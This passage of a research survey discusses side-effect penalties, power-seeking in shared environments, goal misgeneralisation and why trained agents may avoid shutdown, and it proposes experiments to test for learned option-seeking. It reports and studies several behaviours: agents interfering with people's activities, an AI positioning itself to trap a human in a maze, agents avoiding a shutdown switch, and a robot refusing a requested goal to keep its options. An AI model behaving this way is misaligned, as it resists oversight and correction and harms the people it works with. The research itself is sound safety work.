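The fourth grid world is a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal elsewhere, and the fastest path leaves the sushi alone. The exact future-task agent without a default comparison took a longer path to move the sushi off the belt. The network version did so 0.64 times per episode on average. Agents with no auxiliary reward, or with a reward for returning to the start, never did.

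Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can't reach any state in which the sushi still exists. The agent has no current use for the sushi, but those states are among its possible future goals.

In a deterministic world, an agent can never add to the set of states it can reach, because any state it can reach after an action was already reachable before. It can raise its average goal-reaching value only by getting closer to goals or by preventing losses that would otherwise happen. When people's ordinary activities cause those losses, rewarding average value rewards the agent for stopping those activities.

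Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. By their definition, an agent has one if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more auxiliary reward than a baseline policy, which represents what happens by default, such as the agent doing nothing.

Their simplest example has two states. By default the world moves from the first state to the second and can't go back, but the agent can keep it in the first. Staying put earns more auxiliary reward whenever

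F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the first and second state will be the future goal. At γ = 0.99, the agent should prevent the change even if it is 99 times more likely to need the second state than the first. It can always move to the second state later, at the cost of one step's delay.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that empowerment has the same problem, because an agent that maximised it would also try to stop others from removing its options.

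### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start for the same number of steps. Both agents then pursue the future goal, and the real one gets its reward only when both have arrived. If they need N and N′ steps, the value of the goal is

E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

In the restaurant, the reference agent lets the person eat the sushi, so it can never reach a goal that involves the sushi. Such goals are then worth nothing to the real agent, which gains nothing by taking the dish. With this comparison, interference fell to zero for the exact agent and to 0.05 per episode for the network agent. The number of side effects in each of the other worlds stayed the same.

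The proof that the comparison works in any deterministic environment is short.

1. For a given goal and moment, N and N′ are fixed numbers, and the agent's value is γ^max(N, N′).
2. The larger of the two numbers is at least N′. Since γ is below 1, the value can't exceed γ^N′.
3. This limit holds for every goal and at every moment, so it also holds for the weighted sum that makes up the total auxiliary reward.
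4. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent and earns exactly γ^N′. No other policy can therefore earn more auxiliary reward.

The same limit removes any reward for getting closer to goals than the reference agent is. The agent can lose auxiliary reward by destroying options, but it can't gain any by accumulating them.

This result is weaker when events are random. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Suppose a future task requires the vase, and the method simulates the reference agent's world independently of the real one. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the agent keeps the person out, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere. Using the same random events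 in both worlds would fix this, because the vase would then survive in both or in neither. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

The comparison can also give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Once it has collected the reward, it has an incentive to put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken by default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue.

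An alternative baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on its latest step only. This avoids the incentive to put the vase back, but it can miss delayed damage. If an agent opens the front door to go to a shop and lets in wind that will soon knock over a vase, then by the next step the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Designers have to consider such cases when choosing a baseline, and even "doing nothing" can be hard to define for a machine that has no equivalent action.

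### Whose future tasks?

The baseline stops the agent from protecting its options against other people, but the agent is still protecting its own options. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) argues that an agent should consider how its actions affect the wellbeing and agency of others. It keeps the general form of the auxiliary reward but replaces the agent's own future values with those of whoever uses the environment next. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach to planning, defining negative side effects by how they affect other agents' agency.

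*Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop paper by the same group (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues), compares the two rewards in a simulated kitchen that two agents use in turn. In one version, the first agent values the next agent's task as if it were doing that task itself. In the other, it takes the next agent's actual abilities into account. Neither version uses a default comparison. Each table cell gives the first agent's extra steps, then the next agent's.

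| What the first agent considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own task | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, fails | 0, 0 |
| Its own ability to do the next task | 1, 0 | 1, fails | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's ability | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the two agents have the same abilities, and both rewards lead the first agent to close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In Peanut, the next agent has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. An agent that imagines only itself in the kitchen does a one-step quick clean instead. In Salt, a tall agent puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to get it. In Cookies, the first agent turns on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next agent two steps.

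These tests are small, and the first agent knew exactly how valuable each state would be to the next agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't address how an agent could learn this about real people.

Other people's interests can also conflict with one another. In an example from the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) describe three agents heading for the same exit, with one agent's garden on the shortest path. When the acting agent gives the garden's owner enough weight, it accepts a penalty of 50 to build a fence. The fence protects the garden but reduces the third agent's options, forcing it to take a longer route. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could use the same method to make an agent deliberately reduce others' wellbeing or agency.

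### POWER in a shared maze

When two agents share an environment, we can calculate whether positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, did this for a 31-cell maze. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The human first learns the best policy for each of its reward functions while the AI moves at random. The AI then trains against those fixed policies, on rewards statistically independent of the human's.

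Each agent's POWER is its average value over these pairs of reward functions, after the usual subtraction and rescaling. The human's POWER is a form of suboptimal POWER, because the human learned its policies before the AI did and can't adapt to the AI.

The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all their possible positions. A negative correlation means positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other.

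| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

When the agents couldn't share a cell, short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they were next to each other, so they had a common interest in staying apart. For far-sighted agents, the same rule made the conflict worse. The AI had the most POWER in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

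The correlations in the first row are negative, even though the agents there can walk through each other, because of how their goals are chosen. Harris explains in a note to the post that each agent draws a separate reward for every combination of the two agents' positions, so whenever one moves, the other faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's goals concerned only its own position, as in many of the goal-reaching experiments described earlier, neither agent's POWER would depend on where the other stood, and the correlations in the first row would be exactly zero.

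Harris describes the results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples. Harris also reports that, in early tests, the other agent's behaviour while the human was learning affected the results fairly strongly. A human who could keep learning might also avoid the corridor.

The AI in this maze received only the rewards for its sampled goals. The calculations show that trapping the human is valuable on average, but the AI wouldn't necessarily do it for any particular goal. If a designer also rewarded the AI for its own POWER, it would have a reason to head for the blocking positions whatever its current goal was, much as the agent in the restaurant went out of its way to take the sushi. Comparing each goal's value with what the AI could achieve by default would remove that extra reason, provided the human's movements were predictable.

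## Could keeping options open become a goal the agent has learned?

An agent could come to prefer keeping its options open even if nobody rewards it for that. Training determines how the agent behaves in the situations it practises, but many different learned goals can produce the same behaviour there. Practising goals that destroy options would rule out a strong preference of this kind, but the agent's goal sampler may leave such goals out. In several experiments, networks have learned to pursue things that were merely useful or nearby during training. But there seems to be no published study that measures POWER-seeking in an autotelic agent.

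### Features, habits and preferences

If the environment resets after every goal, nothing in the objective favours keeping options open for the robot at the hub with three rooms and a pit. The robot could still learn to treat places with many exits as special, and the different ways it might do so would have very different effects on its behaviour.

The network might develop a feature, meaning an internal signal that is high in places from which many goals are close. In a network built like Schaul and colleagues' factorised table, this information is there almost automatically. With φ(s) for the state's list of numbers and ψ(g) for the goal's, the value is the sum of the products of matching entries:

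V(s, g) = φ(s) · ψ(g), so E[ V(s, g) ] = φ(s) · E[ ψ(g) ]

One fixed set of weights, E[ψ(g)], therefore turns a state's list into its average value over all goals. But a robot told to go to the west room uses the list for the west room to choose its actions, not the average.

The robot might also develop a habit of going to the hub first. Nearly every route between two rooms passes through the hub, so this is the right first move for most combinations of room and goal. If someone later opened a door directly between two rooms, the robot might still go through the hub, even if someone had also bricked up the hub's other exits.

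A robot that preferred to keep its options open would give something up to do so. It might refuse to enter the pit even when its goal was to enter it, or walk further to avoid a door that locks behind it. It would also use methods unfamiliar to it, such as wedging the door open.

Turner and Tadepalli's criterion for power-seeking depends only on where a policy's actions lead, so both a habit and a preference can meet it. Goal misgeneralisation is also usually defined by behaviour. It means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designer didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) states that this doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire.

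### Many goals fit the same training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what a trained agent will do in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the designer's. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the agent acted optimally in every state it visited during training.

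In the platform game CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the far end of the level during training, the set of rewards consistent with that training includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end.

Suppose the agent is in a state it has never visited, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unvisited states. The argument has four steps.

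1. The rewards of unvisited states made no difference during training, so we can swap them around and still have a goal that fits the training.
2. Take any goal in the set for which shutting down is best. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, whereas a patient agent can collect the reward of a state it keeps returning to many times. Shutting down can be best only if its reward is higher than the reward of each such state.
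3. Swap the shutdown reward with that of one state the agent can keep returning to. It can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer best.
4. The same swap works for each of the n states of this kind. By the count that Turner and Tadepalli applied to Pac-Man, at least n times as many goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down, a share of at least n/(n + 1) if we leave out indifferent goals.

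Suppose that the discount factor γ is 0.9, shutting down gives a one-time reward of 50, and staying in a certain room gives 3 per step. Staying is worth 30 in total, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, staying is worth 500 and shutting down is worth 3, so the agent stays. With nine such rooms, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under at least 90% of the goals for which the agent isn't indifferent.

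Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal. A robot that has only habits gives the argument nothing to count.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative. If every state cost the agent 1 per step, shutting down would be attractive because it would pay only once.
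- The agent is patient enough for repeated visits to count for more than a single one.
- The agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. The rewards of familiar states are not free to swap, because they affect whether a goal fits the training.

This result depends mostly on the goal being chosen at random. A reward function that gives zero to every unvisited state also fits the training, and an agent that learned it would be indifferent to shutdown. If networks tend to learn such reward functions, the fraction n/(n + 1) predicts their behavior poorly.

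There is good evidence that the choice isn't random. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the arbitrary colour channel through which the agent had learned to detect its target. By contrast, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their maze agents more than colour did.

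So what an agent learns depends on details of its images and its network that have nothing to do with options. This undermines the exact fraction, but it doesn't show whether real training produces shutdown-avoiding goals more or less often than a random draw would.

### What irreversible goals rule out

A goal-conditioned agent's learned reward can depend on both the state and the goal it is given. The training-compatible set then contains the reward functions that fit the agent's behaviour on every state-goal pair it has practised.

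Suppose the robot at the hub has learned to give success at the stated goal a value of 1, and to give weight κ to the share of the four places it can still reach at the end. After entering a room it can still reach all four, but after entering the pit it can reach only the pit.

When the goal is a room, the robot gets 1 + κ for going there. It does so unless κ is below −4/3, in which case having options counts so heavily against the room that the robot goes to the pit instead. When the goal is the pit, the robot faces the same choice as it did with a designer's bonus of weight β, so it enters the pit if κ is below 4/3.

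| Goals practised | Values of κ that fit perfect performance |
|---|---|
| Three rooms | Above −4/3 |
| Three rooms and the pit | Between −4/3 and 4/3 |

If the sampler never draws the pit as a goal, a robot with κ = 0 and one with κ = 3 behave identically throughout training, and they can't be told apart until someone asks for the pit. If the sampler does draw the pit, the robot with κ = 3 refuses and earns no reward, and training corrects it.

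Training stops correcting the robot once it enters the pit on request, as it does when κ = 1. But if the pit were so large that this robot had only an even chance of finding its target there in time, entering would be worth 0.75 and staying out would be worth 1. The robot would then refuse, although the designer would want it to try.

Irreversible shortcuts can reveal much weaker preferences. Like the robot that went around the vase, a robot with κ above roughly 0.04 would take a two-step detour to keep half of its options, losing about 2% of its reward. Real training may not be precise enough to correct such a small loss.

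This argument is about which learned goals are possible, and it leaves open which are likely. A network that has learned to go to a thousand different places on request may extend that rule to the pit, as Schaul and colleagues' agents did with goals they had never practised. That rule seems more natural to learn than "go where you are told, unless you would lose your options", but only an experiment can settle which one a network learns.

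### How often must such goals come up?

Suppose the sampler picks the pit as the goal in a share α of episodes and the robot always refuses that goal. Its average success is then 1 − α. Training that stops within a small distance ε of the best possible score may leave the refusal in place whenever α is no larger than ε.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for proxy goals, which lead to the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in some others. The paper also measures how common the situations that reveal the difference had to be.

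In one task, a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze, so going to the corner was a good proxy. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. The third involved keys and chests. The researchers trained agents on sets of levels in which following the proxy did not lead to the goal between 0.001% and 10% of the time. They then tested the agents on levels where it almost never did.

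With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in the corner and chest tasks pursued the proxy unless revealing levels made up at least about 10% of the mixture. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. If these figures carried over to keeping options open, which nobody has checked, a single pit among a thousand equally likely goals would come up too rarely to correct a refusal.

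Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that train more often on levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In the corner task, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest version worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tested. An autotelic agent's sampler could choose goals in a similar way, and a pit that the robot could enter but didn't would have the highest possible regret.

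It is hard to know the best possible result. The strongest version calculated it exactly with a separate algorithm. A more practical version used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level, but one method that relied on this estimate did worse than ordinary training in the chest task. A robot that had never entered the pit would have a best result of zero there, so its refusal would look just like inability. A sampler that chose goals by success rate would also fail to distinguish the two and would drop the goal.

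### What trained agents pursue in new situations

The closest experiment to learned option-seeking is probably Langosco and colleagues' version of the key and chest task. An agent in a maze collected keys, each of which could open one chest. It was rewarded only for opening chests, so keys were useful only for that purpose. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

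The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

This shows that an agent can learn to pursue something that was only a means to an end. But it suggests that the agent learned to pursue keys rather than the options they provide. An agent that valued options themselves would have ignored spare keys once no chests were left to open, and keys already in its inventory, which can't be collected again.

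Langosco and colleagues' analysis of CoinRun gives another reason for caution. Their agent had two parts, a critic that estimated the value of each situation and an actor that chose the moves. In training, the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. The critic learned to value positions beside that wall most, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the positions the critic valued most.

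The two parts had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards. Similarly, a universal value function might assign high values to states with many options while the number of options had no effect on the policy. Or the policy might lead the agent toward such states for reasons that weren't reflected in the values.

Brown and Young's experiments address whether a learned preference can be consistent and whether it survives later training. They trained 108 maze agents to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross. Twelve had the same target throughout, and the other 96 switched to another target for a second stage. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects.

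Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet their choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after training on the second.

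This makes it plausible that a robot trained first on reversible goals would keep whatever attitude to options it learned then, as long as later training didn't penalise it. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of targets, and the targets were objects rather than positions with more or fewer exits. A variant of their predictive model that ignored the order of training did nearly as well as the full model, so order may account for little of the variation.

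None of these agents received its goal as an input. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied agents in a simple environment where the experimenter could explicitly specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment were acting as unofficial goal inputs. If so, a doorway or a crossing could in principle act as a goal input for a robot.

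*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that propose their own targets while planning. It argues that adding an estimator of whether a target is feasible reduces goal misgeneralisation, because the agent can then reject bad targets. Such an estimator predicts whether the agent can get to a target, not what it could still reach from there, so it would presumably rate the pit as feasible, just as it would a room.

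Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many examples of goal misgeneralisation depend on very simple systems. He expects fewer kinds of these errors as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, and he points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. A model could still make a mistake that it can explain, but the objection is a good reason for caution in extrapolating from simple agents, such as a mouse in a maze, to more capable ones.

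### Tests that would separate the possibilities

A suitable experiment would train many copies of a goal-conditioned agent in a small deterministic world that resets after every goal, with no credit for later goals. The objective would then give the agents no reason to keep options open, and the experimenter could calculate the POWER of every state exactly. Other copies would be trained with Krakovna and colleagues' reward for average goal-reaching value. Those copies ought to prefer keeping options open, so a test that failed to detect the preference in them would be too weak to use on the others.

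**Asking for an irreversible goal.** The experimenter asks the robot to go to a familiar room after fitting its door with a lock that closes behind the robot. The robot must already know what such locks do, for example from encountering them on the way to other places. It must also be able to get in, so the experimenter should compare its success with its success at a room whose door is equally unfamiliar but harmless. The experimenter could then lengthen the route that avoids a lock to measure how many extra steps the robot will take to keep its options open.

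One test is to give the robot a blank goal input, so that no task explains its movements. The test should use a new layout in which the old hub is a dead end, so that familiar routes and places with many exits lie in different directions. The robot must not have trained with blank inputs while earning rewards for a hidden goal, because that training would have rewarded it for touring the rooms by way of the hub.

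Langosco and colleagues' method for analysing the resulting routes compares how well a path fits the pursuit of some reward with how well it fits a mechanical rule. In a small grid world, the method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that kept going to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

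One test gives a robot a second goal after it finishes the first, without a reset in between, although it has never trained on such sequences. In one condition the robot doesn't know the second goal while it works on the first, and in the other the experimenter announces it in advance. A robot that keeps options open only because it might need them should stop preserving the ones it knows it won't use. If it still makes an extra effort to preserve them, it values them for their own sake.

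| Test | Only a feature | A habit | A preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar room, locking door | Enters | Enters | Refuses, or looks for a way to keep the door open |
| Blank goal, changed layout | Shows no consistent pull towards exits | Follows old routes into the dead end | Goes to places with many exits |
| Next goal announced | Takes the shortest route | Takes the familiar route | Still pays to keep options it won't use |

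An experiment could vary how often irreversible goals occur in training, much as Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied their revealing levels. Separate groups of agents could practise such goals in 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% of their episodes. If agents refuse because training did not distinguish following the goal from protecting options, refusals should be most common in the group that never practised irreversible goals and should disappear once such goals are common enough. If refusals are equally common in every group, something else is causing them.

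Each group needs many agents that differ only in their random seed, because Krakovna and Kramar's result concerns the proportion of learned goals that avoid shutdown. Suppose an experimenter puts 20 such agents in an unfamiliar area with a shutdown switch and nine places they can keep returning to. If all the argument's assumptions hold and the agents aren't indifferent, about 18 or more should avoid the switch. If half of them pressed it, at least one assumption would have to be wrong, and the first to suspect would be that goals are chosen at random.
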